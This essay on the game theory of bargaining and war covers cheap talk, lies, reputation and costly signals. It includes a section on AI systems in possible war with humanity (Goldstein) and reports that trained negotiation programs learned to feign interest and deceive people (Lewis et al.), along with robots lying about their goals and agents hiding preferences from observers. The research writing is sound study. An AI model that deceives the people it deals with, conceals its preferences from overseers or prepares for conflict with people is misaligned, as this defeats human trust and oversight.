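In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that people and AI systems would be especially likely to disagree about their relative strength. He considers future systems with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with people's. Scores on standard tests of AI ability do not show a system's chance of winning a war. A conflict might be fought over data and networks, with no earlier wars of that kind to learn from, and biological weapons might have no effect on the AI side. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in new situations, their inner workings are hard to interpret, and they may make decisions far faster than people can.

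These reasons show that a fight would be hard to predict, but not that the two sides would predict it differently. If both sides give each an even chance of winning, they see the same bargaining range, however unsure they are. Goldstein recognises this and adds three reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems and people may analyse evidence differently. People may be overconfident, because many assume that AI will always be docile. And each side may bluff, which could have a larger effect when so little is known about AI capabilities.

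Bluffing fits the rationalist explanation, but overconfidence and different ways of analysing the same evidence do not. Goldstein says that war may occur even if both parties play their optimal strategy, whereas overconfidence is a mistake, and analysing the same evidence differently amounts to having different priors or limited reasoning. Either could still prevent a settlement. If a fight does each side damage equal to 10 percent of what is at stake, people who are certain of winning will want at least 90 percent, and the AI will settle for the rest only if it gives itself no more than a 20 percent chance of winning.

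Goldstein's points about measurement matter more if an AI system knows its own strength and people do not. People are then in A's position in the running example, and the risk depends on how far apart the possible strengths are. If A's chance of winning is s higher against a weak opponent than against a strong one, A gambles when q, the chance that its opponent is strong, is below s/(s + 0.2). This threshold is 1/3 when s is 0.1, 5/7 when s is 0.5, and 7/9 when s is 0.7. So the less people know about what an AI system could do, the more likely it can be that the system is strong and they would still gamble. But a system that behaves unpredictably in new situations may not know its own strength either, and then it has less private information for people to misjudge.

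Goldstein recommends better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research into how AI systems work, war games, and designing AI systems to analyse data as people do. The last addresses differences in priors and reasoning, while tests address missing information. If an AI system already knows its own strength, a test that informs people removes the reason to gamble. But if the system doesn't know its strength and people keep the results to themselves, the test gives them private information that neither side had before.

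## Why agents cannot simply tell each other the truth

So far, A has gambled because it did not know B's strength or B's cost of fighting. B knows both and could tell A, and if A believed B, they would avoid a fight. Fearon asks what stops rational states from sharing what they know. Each side wants to avoid a fight, but it also wants a good settlement, which gives it a reason to lie.

### Why every type sends the same message

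Fearon adds a step to his model that lets B announce anything it likes about its interests and willingness to fight before A makes its demand. The announcement is cheap talk, meaning that it has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be checked.

In the earlier example with two types and even odds, a determined B would concede up to 0.6 and a half-hearted B up to 0.8. If A believed whatever B said, it would demand 0.6 from a B that claimed to be determined and 0.8 from one that admitted to being half-hearted. A half-hearted B would therefore lie, because it would keep 0.4 by lying and only 0.2 by telling the truth. Since both types claim to be determined, A learns nothing from the claim and makes the same demand it would have made if B had stayed silent. If A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B is determined, that demand is 0.8, and the chance of a fight is still 40 percent.

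Honesty would leave B no worse off than this. A determined B would get 0.4 by conceding 0.6, the same as it gets by fighting, and a half-hearted B would still get 0.2. A would gain 0.08 on average, because there would be no fights. But once A relies on B's honesty, a half-hearted B can gain 0.2 by claiming to be determined. A determined B cannot prevent this, since a half-hearted B can repeat anything a determined B says.

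Fearon's proof extends this reasoning to any number of types and messages. If two messages led A to make different demands, any B that would accept the larger demand would do better to send the message that brings the smaller one. The other message could come only from types that would rather fight than accept the larger demand, so making that demand would certainly start a fight. A would never make it, because A can instead demand a share equal to its chance of winning, which every type accepts. A must therefore make the same demand whatever B says. Since A's beliefs after the various messages average out to its initial belief, this is also the demand it would have made without any talk. Talk can therefore change A's beliefs without changing its demand or the overall risk of a fight.

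The proof covers only cases in which A does not choose at random among several demands, though Fearon conjectures that the result holds generally. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, prove a similar result without that restriction. In their model, a buyer and a seller can talk for any number of rounds before the seller names a price for a single item, and the talk improves neither side's average payoff. When only B's cost is private, Fearon's game has the same form as this sale, with B's cost in place of the buyer's value for the item, so randomising is unlikely to make talk useful in that case either.

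Talk can fail even when honesty would help both sides. In one of Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's examples, an item costs the seller either nothing (a 60 percent chance) or $40. It is worth $10 (65 percent), $50 (30 percent) or $100 (5 percent) to the buyer. Without talk, the seller asks $50 whatever her cost. The buyer then proposes to say one word if his value is $50 and another if it is $10 or $100. If the seller believed him, she would ask $50 after the first word. After the second, she would ask $10 if the item cost her nothing and $100 if it cost her $40. But a buyer who values the item at $50 would then say the second word, because it gives him a 60 percent chance of paying only $10 and he can refuse to pay $100.

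If the buyer followed the code honestly, the seller's average profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's average gain from $2.50 to $2.70. But a buyer with a value of $50 gains nothing by admitting it. If he uses the other word, he has a 60 percent chance of paying only $10, for an average gain of $24. A seller who foresees this ignores the code, so neither of them gets the benefits of honesty.

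### Reasons for giving a false picture

In this model, every type of B wants to seem as determined as possible. Agents exaggerate their strength or resolve to win concessions or deter later challenges. In a sale, they exaggerate their readiness to walk away, as when a buyer understates what an item is worth to him.

An agent may also hide its strength to protect a plan of attack or keep the advantage of surprise, as Japan did in 1904. It may want its opponent to think it is strong while keeping the reasons secret. Fearon finds it plausible that such secrecy causes disagreements about relative strength, but he admits that nobody had worked out the theory. There is also little historical evidence for it. If hidden strength often mattered, leaders who found an opponent unexpectedly firm in a crisis should have concluded that they were less likely to win. Fearon knows of no clear case of this,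 although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight.

Agents sometimes hide their intentions because they want to avoid blame. A state that is willing to fight may pretend otherwise so that its own public, or a third state, does not see it as the aggressor. Its opponent may then underestimate the danger and concede too little. An agent may also misreport its preferences now to do better in a later negotiation.

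### Lies, bluffs, misleading truths and silence

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. A bluff is a threat or show of readiness that the agent does not intend to follow through on. An agent can also mislead by saying nothing, or by making a true statement from which it expects the listener to draw a false conclusion.

It is hard to say whether an opening price that nobody takes literally is dishonest. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2015), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied eBay listings that let buyers offer less than the asking price. The average first offer was about 63 percent of that price, so buyers do not treat it as the seller's limit. A seller who asks $100 but would take $70 has not lied, because she would sell for $100. She misrepresents her position only if she means buyers to think her limit is higher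 than it is. A seller who says "forty-two dollars and not a penny less" but would take $40 is lying, even if every experienced buyer ignores the claim.

Bluffs can be harder to identify. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser describe a car buyer who threatens to go to a competitor. The salesperson assumes that he is bluffing, but will take him more seriously if he produces the competitor's business card. The card is genuine, but it misleads if the buyer does not intend to go back there. A buyer who has not decided what to do is not lying about his plans, but he is still bluffing if he wants to seem decided. A shop's promise to beat any competitor's price can mislead even when it is sincere, because most customers take it as a sign that the price is already low and few ever use it.

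An agent can withhold information without misrepresenting it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a worker who knows which of two jobs a company needs done. If she tells the company, it hires her to do that job, which is worth 2 to her and 5 to the company. If she says nothing, the company does better to hire her as a well-paid manager than to guess, and each gets 3. She gains by keeping quiet, but this is not misrepresentation, because the company knows she is withholding something.

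Silence can mislead when the listener treats it as an answer. In another of Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's examples, a seller asks a buyer which of two goods he values more and tells him she will take silence to mean the first. A buyer who prefers the second and says nothing has in effect given a false answer. The buyer might well prefer not to be asked, because the question raises the seller's average profit from $335 to $339 and lowers the buyer's average gain from $15 to $11.

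These distinctions matter for ethics and law, but the cheap-talk result does not depend on them, because B's words affect A only through what A infers from them. Under a ban on false statements, B could still mislead A with true ones or say nothing. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical studies assume either that agents can withhold information but not lie, or that they can say anything without penalty.

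People often fall between these extremes. Many dislike lying, so when a buyer says that his spouse told him not to offer more than $500, the seller has some reason to believe him. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which people who could talk while bargaining captured more of the gains from trade than is theoretically possible for agents who lie whenever they benefit from it. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they could gain by lying.

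### When talk does inform

Talk can convey information when the listener's false belief would also hurt the speaker. In Farrell and Rabin's simplest example, a company can give Sally a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie about her ability. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, the company learns nothing from what she says. B is in this second situation in Fearon's model, because every type of B wants to face the smallest possible demand.

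In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyse cases where the two sides' interests partly align. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she wants the company to think it is 0.05 higher than it is, because she would like a higher wage but not a job she cannot do. If the company believed any exact figure she gave, she would add 0.05 to the true one. If it expected this and subtracted 0.05, she would add 0.1.

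Vaguer statements can still be honest. If Sally says only whether her ability is above or below 0.4, the company estimates it at 0.7 or 0.2, the middle of each range. When her true ability is 0.35, she would like the company to believe 0.40. An estimate of 0.2 is closer to that than 0.7, so she truthfully says her ability is below 0.4. When it is 0.45, she would like the company to believe 0.50, which is closer to 0.7, so she truthfully says it is above 0.4.

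Sobel and Crawford find that whenever talk is informative, the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. In this example there can be at most three ranges. If Sally wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, nothing she said would be credible.

Even when honesty would benefit Sally, the company could rationally ignore her if it expected her words to be meaningless, and she would then have no reason to choose them carefully. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one always exists. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd when the parties share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. People start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

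A buyer and a seller can also have partly shared interests. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser imagine a dealer with one car, either red or blue, which cost her $30. Half of the buyers would pay $40 for a car in their favourite colour and nothing for the other. The rest would pay $48 for their favourite and $46 for the other. Without talk, the dealer asks $46 and sells only to the second group. If the buyer names his favourite colour before he knows the car's, she can ask $40 when it matches and be sure of a sale. Her average profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's average gain from $0.50 to $2. This benefit depends on buyers telling the truth about their favourite colour, even though they would neither gain nor lose by lying.

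*Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons 1989) explains that talk can also show whether an agent is willing to negotiate at all. A seller who admits that she is open to offers will probably get a lower price but is more likely to make a sale. Suppose that saying "open to offers" gives her a 90 percent chance of selling at $60, while saying "firm price" gives her a 50 percent chance of selling at $80. If the item is worth $20 to her, she expects to gain $36 by inviting offers and $30 by standing firm. If it is worth $50 to her, she expects to gain only $9 by inviting offers and $15 by standing firm. Each seller therefore does best by telling the truth. This cannot happen in Fearon's model, because every type of B prefers a smaller demand and gives up nothing to get it.

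The eBay listings provide evidence of such a trade-off. Backus and colleagues found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 percent lower than items at nearby prices, but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. Sellers who used round numbers were also more likely to accept a given offer, so the round number did indicate a readiness to deal. To check whether differences between the items that only buyers could see explained these results, the researchers used British listings with prices that were round in pounds but not in the converted dollar prices shown to American buyers. The comparison confirmed that the round number itself had an effect.

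Ordinary messages can help too. eBay's German site did not let bargainers send messages with their offers until May 2016. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, report that the change made negotiations 7 percent more likely to succeed for bargainers who sent a message. The effect grew over the first four weeks as sellers learned what to write. Experienced sellers were polite and warned buyers about fees they might not expect. This suggests that at least some of the benefit came from clarifying matters both sides wanted clear, rather than from sellers revealing the lowest price they would accept.

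Repeated dealings can make honesty worthwhile even when the two sides' interests conflict in each deal. In Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's example, a seller whose goods cost her nothing deals repeatedly with the same buyer. In each round, the item is worth either $4 or $9 to him, with equal probability, and both value a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now. If they cannot communicate, the seller always asks $9, because a 50% chance of $9 is better than a sure $4. If they can, the buyer states his value every fourth round, and the seller charges him that amount in that round and the other amount in the next three.

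A buyer who admits that the item is worth $9 to him gains nothing in that round, but can then buy at $4 for three rounds, which is worth about $6.10 to him. Claiming $4 would gain him $5 at once and nothing in the next three rounds, so he tells the truth. If the seller breaks her promise of a low price, the price returns to $9 for good. Keeping the promise is worth at least $15.58 to her over four rounds, against $15.48 for breaking it. The arrangement depends on patience. If the buyer valued a dollar in the next round at only 80 cents now, the three cheap rounds would be worth $4.88 to him, and he would lie to get the immediate $5.

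### The July crisis of 1914

Fearon's main example of a true warning that failed comes from the weeks before the First World War. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria-Hungary's plans to crush Serbia. The risk of a general war depended on whether Russia, and then Britain, would fight. Fearon asks why the Germans did not simply ask the Russians and the British what they would do.

On 21 July Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have given the same warning to restrain Austria even if it had meant to back down, so the Germans could learn little from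 it. Jagow discounted Russia's protests before he had heard this one, which fits Fearon's account but would also fit wishful thinking.

Each side suspected the other of bluffing. On 26 July Germany's ambassador in London began to report that Britain might join France and Russia. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, worried that the British and French might think Germany's threat to fight was a bluff and answer it with a "counterbluff".

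Bethmann was also hiding Germany's intentions. If people knew how strongly Germany was backing Austria, Germany would look like the aggressor, which could cost him the support of the German Social Democrats and turn British opinion against Germany. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and he pretended to support a British proposal for a peace conference. The historian Luigi Albertini, whom Fearon cites, thought that Bethmann's only aim on 27 July was "to throw dust in the eyes of Grey", the British foreign secretary. Grey may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. By then, Austria and Germany had taken steps that were hard to reverse.

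Historians dispute whether the First World War was a miscalculation. Fritz Fischer and his followers argue that German leaders wanted it, in which case they might have gone ahead even if they had believed every warning. Fearon replies that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands. He would also ask why, even if they wanted war, the two sides did not first agree on terms that both preferred to fighting.

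Fearon accepts that German leaders had another motive. They feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia could not credibly promise not to use it later against Austria's interests in the Balkans. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk one. In the model, a state that expects its position to worsen loses less by fighting now, so it makes larger demands. War is more likely if that state also cannot tell a true warning from a bluff.

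## Misreporting preferences now to bargain better later

Agents sometimes misrepresent their preferences before the bargaining they hope to influence has begun. An agent may understate how much it values a joint project so that others will pay more of the cost. It may feign interest in something it doesn't want so that it can later give it up in exchange for something else. Or it may act tough in one dispute so that later opponents will expect the same.

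Whether an agent gains by overstating or understating how much it cares depends on how others will use the information. In a dispute that could end in a fight, an agent wants to seem to care a great deal about the stakes, but it does better by seeming to care little when agents share the cost of something they all want.

### Sharing the cost of a project

Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 8 to each of two agents. Each agent declares a value for the project. They go ahead if the declared values add up to at least 10, and they share the cost in proportion to those values. If both tell the truth, each pays 5 and gains 3.

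If one of them declares 3 instead, the declarations total 11 and the project still goes ahead. The agent that lied pays 3/11 of the cost, or 2.73, and gains 5.27. The honest agent pays 7.27 and gains only 0.73. But if both declare 3, the total is 6 and they build nothing, although the project would have left them a combined 6 better off. The agents have a reason to lie even though their declarations determine how much each pays and so are not cheap talk.

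Lying need not stop the project if each agent knows how much the other values it. For example, both could declare a value of 5. Declaring less would stop the project and declaring more would raise an agent's own share of the cost, so neither would want to change its declaration.

The danger is greater when worths are private. Suppose the project is worth either 8 or 3 to each agent, with equal probability, and agents can declare only these two values. If everyone told the truth, an agent with a worth of 8 would gain 3 half the time and 0.73 the other half, or 1.86 on average. By declaring 3, it would gain 5.27 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 2.64 on average, so it would lie. But if every such agent lied, no project would go ahead, and one of them could gain 0.73 by telling the truth instead.

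In equilibrium, agents who value the project at 8 are truthful roughly 48 percent of the time, and each expects to gain only 1.28. Two such agents fail to build the project 27 percent of the time.

### Programs that declare their preferences first

*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) analyses this problem for programs that different companies have designed to pursue their own goals. Before negotiating, two programs simultaneously declare how much their goals are worth to them. They then negotiate as if the declarations were true, and agree on a plan that gives each the same apparent gain. A program therefore saves half a unit of work for each unit by which it understates the worth of its goals, as long as the two still reach an agreement.

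Both programs know what each goal would cost a program working alone. If both declare that their goals are worth more than that cost, they negotiate normally. If only one does, it can make the other a single take-it-or-leave-it offer or pursue its own goal alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare two rules for the case where both declare too little to justify working alone. Under the strict rule, the negotiation ends and neither program does anything. Under the tolerant rule, they may still agree on a joint plan.

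In the shared project, neither agent would pay 10 alone for something worth 8, so under the strict rule even two honest agents would build nothing. The tolerant rule lets them build it, but if one honestly declares 8, the other does best by declaring 2, which brings the total to exactly 10. The agent that declared 2 then pays 2 and gains 6, while the honest agent gains nothing. The strict rule is therefore more stable but wastes more opportunities.

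Some understatement does no harm. If the project were worth 12 to each agent, both could declare 10, the cost of building it alone, and still agree to pay 5 each. But neither rule gives agents a reason to declare what their goals are really worth.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest that agents may not exploit the tolerant rule in practice, because an agent must know the other side's worth to be sure a lie will work. That seems too hopeful, since an agent has reason to lie if lying leaves it better off on average. In the example with private worths, an agent with a worth of 8 gains on average by declaring 3 whenever it thinks there is more than a 24 percent chance that the other will declare 8.

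Programs can also lie about what they want. In one example, two robots are rearranging blocks. Each would need eight moves to reach its goal alone, but together they can achieve both goals in eight moves, an average of four each. One robot pretends to have a looser goal, which it could reach alone in two moves. The other robot then agrees to do six of the eight moves. The only arrangement that satisfies both the honest robot's goal and the pretended one also satisfies the liar's real goal, so the liar achieves that goal with only two moves.

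This lie works because one robot's actions can achieve the other's goal by accident. By contrast, a delivery robot that hid a letter would still have to deliver it itself. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not find a rule that would make the robots declare their goals truthfully.

A robot can also pretend not to care about something that both sides want. In another example, two robots want to swap the same pair of blocks but disagree about where to put a third. If they are honest, they share the work of the swap and toss a fair coin over the third block, and each expects to gain 2. If one pretends not to care much about the swap, the other has to compensate it with better odds in the coin toss. The liar wins the toss four times out of seven and expects to gain 2.57, while the other expects 1.43.

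### Conceding what one never wanted

Feigned interest works the opposite way. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) gives the example of a man and a woman dividing three apples and three oranges. Every piece of fruit is worth $5 to him. Each apple is worth $10 to her, and the oranges are worth nothing to her. If both are honest, an equal deal gives her two apples and him the rest, so each gets fruit they value at $20. If she pretends to like all fruit equally, she can offer him the three oranges in return for the three apples. He thinks each of them is getting $15 worth of fruit, but her share is worth $30 to her.

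The lie is easy to believe because negotiators often assume that the other side wants the same things they do. Gratch and colleagues asked 75 people to imagine such a negotiation and gave all of them the same final offer. 88 percent accepted when the opponent falsely claimed to share their preferences, compared with 58 percent when it described its preferences honestly, because they could then see that it was keeping most of the benefit. The deals were imagined, so people might behave differently with real money.

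The liar needs to know what the other side wants before lying. Someone who claims to like apples best may learn that the other person likes them least, and must then accept unwanted apples or admit the lie. The victim can also test the claim by proposing the reverse deal. If the woman really liked all fruit equally, she would be just as happy with the three oranges.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) reported a well-known early case of this tactic in trained programs. They collected 5,808 written negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. The items were worth 10 points in total to each person, but the two people valued them differently and could not see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both scored nothing.

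The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate the human negotiators. They then improved it in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the program practised against a fixed copy of the imitator and adjusted itself to score more points. With planning, it simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible messages and sent the one with the best expected score.

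In one conversation, a program with both improvements valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at nothing. It first asked for the hats and all four books, offering only the ball. When the person refused, it gave up the books and kept the hats. It scored 10 and the person scored 6. Lewis and colleagues found many cases like this and concluded that their programs had learnt to deceive without anyone designing them to. But they did not report how often it happened, and a program that had merely learnt to start with a large demand might have opened the same way.

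The improved programs bargained harder, and people walked away from them more often. The scores below count a failed negotiation as zero.

| Program | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal | Program's average score | Person's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| With planning | 72.1% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| With both | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

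When the program with both improvements reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitator. But it failed to reach a deal so often that its overall average was slightly lower than the imitator's, and the people it dealt with did much worse than the imitator's partners. Against the imitator, the same program had reached a deal 94 percent of the time and averaged 8.3 points. It had practised against a partner that gave in easily. It often just rephrased the same demand, and many people chose to score nothing rather than give in.

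*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites the fall in agreements after reinforcement learning as an example of waste caused by private information. Private information was part of the problem, but the program trained by imitation faced just as much of it and failed less often. The extra failures occurred because the program trained by reinforcement learning bargained harder, having learnt to misjudge how people respond.

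### Why revealing a good position invites harder terms

An agent that will deal with the same partner again has to consider what its behaviour reveals. If a worker produces a lot this year, the employer may demand more next year for the same pay. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

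Laffont and Tirole study a regulator that pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two years. The regulator sees the final cost but not how efficient the firm is or how hard it worked to reduce the cost. After the first year, the regulator uses what it has learnt to set the terms for the second.

Suppose that an effort of e costs the firm e²/2 and reduces the project's cost by e. In the first year the firm keeps whatever it saves, so it does best with an effort of 1. If it makes an effort of 0.9 instead, it saves 0.1 less on the project, but its effort costs 0.095 less, so it loses just 0.005. The regulator, however, mistakes it for a firm whose underlying costs are 0.1 higher, and sets second-year terms on which such a firm would just break even with an effort of 1. The real firm can meet those terms with an effort of 0.9 and make a profit of 0.095.

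A small pretence therefore costs the firm little now and gains it much more later. Laffont and Tirole prove that when efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-year payment scheme leads every type of firm to reveal its efficiency. The problem disappears if the regulator can commit to the same scheme in both years, whatever it learns. But a government often cannot bind its successor, and private contracts rarely cover everything that may come up.

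*The Ratchet Effect* reports surveys of managers between 2011 and 2019 showing that companies raise targets after good performance. A manager who has just done well may find the higher target no harder to reach, so raised targets alone do not prove that good performance is punished. A better test is whether managers find their targets more difficult after a good year.

The same effect can stop a weak side from accepting a peace offer. In Fearon (2007), *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, a government makes an offer to a rebel group every month but cannot promise to keep it open. A strong group can hold out forever, while a weak one risks destruction each month it fights. If only weak groups would accept an offer, accepting it reveals weakness, and the government will offer less from then on.

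Suppose fighting gives the rebels 1 a month, a weak group has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed each month it fights, and rebels value next month at 95 percent of this month. A government that knew the group was weak could offer it as little as 0.34 a month. The group would accept an offer that revealed its weakness only if it got at least 11.5 in the first month, because by fighting one more month it could pass for a strong group and, if it survived, get 1 a month from then on. But a strong group would accept anything above 1 for a month and then go back to war, so no offer can attract only the weak group.

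This problem combines Fearon's two main causes of war. The government does not know whether the group is weak or strong, and it cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns. If it could guarantee that its first offer would be permanent, a weak group could safely accept terms that a strong one would refuse.

### Acting tough for the next opponent

An agent may also want to influence opponents it hasn't met yet. Suppose a chain store faces a different rival in each of 20 towns, one after another. In each town, the store earns 2 if the rival stays out, earns 0 if it accepts the rival's entry, and loses 1 if it responds to entry with a price war. The rival gains 0.5 if the store accepts its entry, loses 0.5 in a price war, and gets nothing if it stays out.

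If everyone knows these payoffs, the store never fights. It has no reason to fight in the last town, because there are no later rivals to deter. The last rival will therefore enter regardless of what happened before, so fighting in the 19th town is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The economist Reinhard Selten found this implausible, since rivals who had seen several price wars would surely become more cautious.

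*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) resolves the paradox by assuming that rivals are slightly unsure of the store's payoffs. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the store is a tough type that always fights. In the last town, an ordinary store does not fight, so the chance of a price war is 10 percent and the rival enters.

With two towns left, an ordinary store has a reason to fight: if ordinary stores never did, a price war would prove that the store was tough and scare off the last rival. But if they always fought, the rival would learn nothing from a price war. In equilibrium they fight one time in nine, so a store that has just fought is equally likely to be tough or ordinary. The last rival is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and it stays out half the time, which is just enough to make up for the cost of the fight.

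The chance of a price war with two towns left is therefore 20 percent. By similar reasoning, it is 40 percent with three left, 80 percent with four left and 100 percent with five or more. A rival stays out if the chance is above one half, so the first 17 rivals stay out. A one-in-ten chance that the store is tough protects even an ordinary store that dislikes price wars in 17 of the 20 towns.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar conclusion about firms that sell at a loss to drive out a competitor. A firm that expects several competitors may recover the loss by frightening off the later ones. Economists had often called selling at a loss irrational because there are cheaper ways to gain a monopoly.

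Reputation does not always prevent a fight. In the example, the 18th rival enters despite a 40 percent chance of a price war, and an ordinary store responds with one a third of the time. Both sides lose from that war, and the store would avoid it if no later rivals were watching. A state may likewise fight over something of little value because it expects other challenges. An opponent that considers only the current dispute could then badly misjudge the state's willingness to fight.

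### When behaviour does not reveal preferences

Watching what agents do instead of listening to what they say may not reveal their preferences, because agents that expect others to learn from their behaviour can change that too. In the project example with private worths, about a third of the agents that declare 3 value the project at 8. In the chain-store example, after 17 towns where no competitor enters, nobody knows any more about the store than at the start.

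*Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) describes this as a problem of identifiability. A model of an agent is unidentifiable if another model predicts the same behaviour, so that no amount of data from that setting can show which one is right. Researchers already face this problem when they try to infer human values from behaviour, because different combinations of preferences and ways of reasoning can lead to the same choice. The problem is worse when agents interact, because an agent's choices then also depend on what it thinks others believe, and it may act to hide its preferences from them.

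His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject low offers, perhaps because they dislike unfair treatment or want a reputation for refusing it.

Suppose a responder considers any share below 0.4 unfair. Accepting such a share lowers its utility by F because of resentment, and rejecting it brings an expected future benefit of I from a tougher reputation. It therefore accepts an unfair share only if the share is larger than F + I. A responder with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05 cares mostly about fairness, while one with F = 0.05 and I = 0.15 cares mostly about reputation. Both reject anything below 0.2, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by their choices, even after a million rounds.

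Suppose a proposer meets one of these responders in a single game that both players know will have no effect on the future. Reputation no longer matters, so the first responder will accept anything above 0.15 and the second anything above 0.05. If the proposer offers just over 0.15, it keeps about 0.85 for certain. An offer just over 0.05 leaves it about 0.95 if it is facing the second responder, but the first would reject the offer and both players would get nothing. A proposer that is 90 percent sure it is facing the second responder expects about 0.855 from the lower offer, so it makes that one.

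Clifton says he chose the 90 percent figure to produce a bad outcome, and the lower offer is the better choice only if the proposer is at least 89.5 percent sure that the responder cares mostly about reputation. If 90 percent of responders do, the offer is a sensible gamble, like A's demands in Fearon's model. But the proposer's confidence came entirely from its initial assumptions, and the games it had watched would not have corrected them if they were wrong.

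Watching responders in anonymous games with no future interaction could help, because those that truly dislike low offers would behave differently there from those that reject them only to bargain better later. But a responder that suspected someone was studying it for later negotiations would have a reason to keep rejecting low offers even in these games.

Clifton recommends choosing an agent's initial assumptions about others carefully, and having it weigh every explanation that fits the data instead of settling on one. A proposer that gave the two explanations equal weight would offer just over 0.15, which the responder would accept under either explanation. If the responder would have taken less, the proposer gives up 0.10 more than it needed to.

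## Costly signals, delay and fighting as ways to reveal information

A strong B gains nothing by saying that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same. It may do better with an act that a weak B would not copy, which economists call a costly signal. A weak B must lose more from the act than it would gain if A took it for strong, while a strong B must lose less than it gains from being believed. B needs such a signal unless it can prove its strength directly, for example by letting A's inspectors count its missiles.

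Fearon lists five signals that states commonly use: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making public commitments that would lose their leaders support at home if proved false.

### What a weak B would not copy

Suppose again that A would beat a weak B seven times out of ten and a strong B two times out of ten, and that a fight costs each side 0.1. A fight is worth 0.2 to a weak B and 0.7 to a strong one. It is worth 0.6 to A against a weak B and 0.1 against a strong one. This time B makes the demand. If A knew B's strength, a weak B could get 0.4 and a strong B 0.9, because B only has to leave A what A would get by fighting. A weak B therefore gains 0.5 if A believes it is strong.

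Some signals cost B something immediately, whatever happens later. If a military parade costs both types the same, it must cost at least 0.5 to deter a weak B. But paying 0.5 would leave a strong B with 0.4, and it could get 0.7 by going to war, so it would pay at most 0.2. A signal of this kind therefore works here only if it costs a strong B much less than a weak one. For instance, a well-trained army might stage a difficult exercise at a cost of 0.1, while a badly trained one would have to spend 0.5 to match it.

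Other signals hurt B only if it backs down. A leader who publicly promises to fight may lose votes or reputation by giving way, but the promise does him no harm if he keeps it. A strong B risks little by making such a promise, because it does not expect to back down. Fearon points out that backing down hurts a leader politically at home only if he answers to somebody there. A leader whose position is perfectly secure has to stake the country's international reputation, pay for an expensive mobilisation, or risk some limited fighting.

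B can also raise the risk of a fight. If A fights instead of accepting B's demand for 0.9, a strong B loses 0.2 and a weak B loses 0.7. Because a weak B has more to lose, this risk can separate the two types when an equal payment by both cannot.

### The price of being believed

How large must the risk be? Suppose A always accepts a demand for 0.4, but accepts a demand for 0.9 only with probability r and otherwise fights. A weak B can be sure of 0.4 by asking for it. If it asks for 0.9 instead, it expects

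0.9r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.7r.

A weak B will not copy a strong B as long as it expects no more than 0.4 from asking for 0.9, so r can be at most 0.2/0.7, or 2/7. When r is 2/7, a strong B that asks for 0.9 expects 0.9r + 0.7(1 − r), or about 0.76. This is far more than 0.4, so it makes the demand despite the risk of war. A now believes that anyone who asks for 0.9 is strong. It is willing to choose at random because accepting the demand and fighting a strong B both give it 0.1.

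A strong B can therefore convince A that it is strong, but only if they fight at least five times out of seven. A has no doubt about B's strength by the time they fight, but it still can't accept the demand every time, because weak Bs would then make it too.

This calculation assumes that a weak B has to fight if A refuses. If it could retreat and settle for 0.4, it would risk nothing by demanding 0.9. The demand would then be cheap talk, and A could never accept it. With a penalty of 0.1 for retreating, A can accept the large demand one time in six. With a penalty of 0.2 or more, a weak B gains nothing by retreating instead of fighting, and A can again accept two times in seven.

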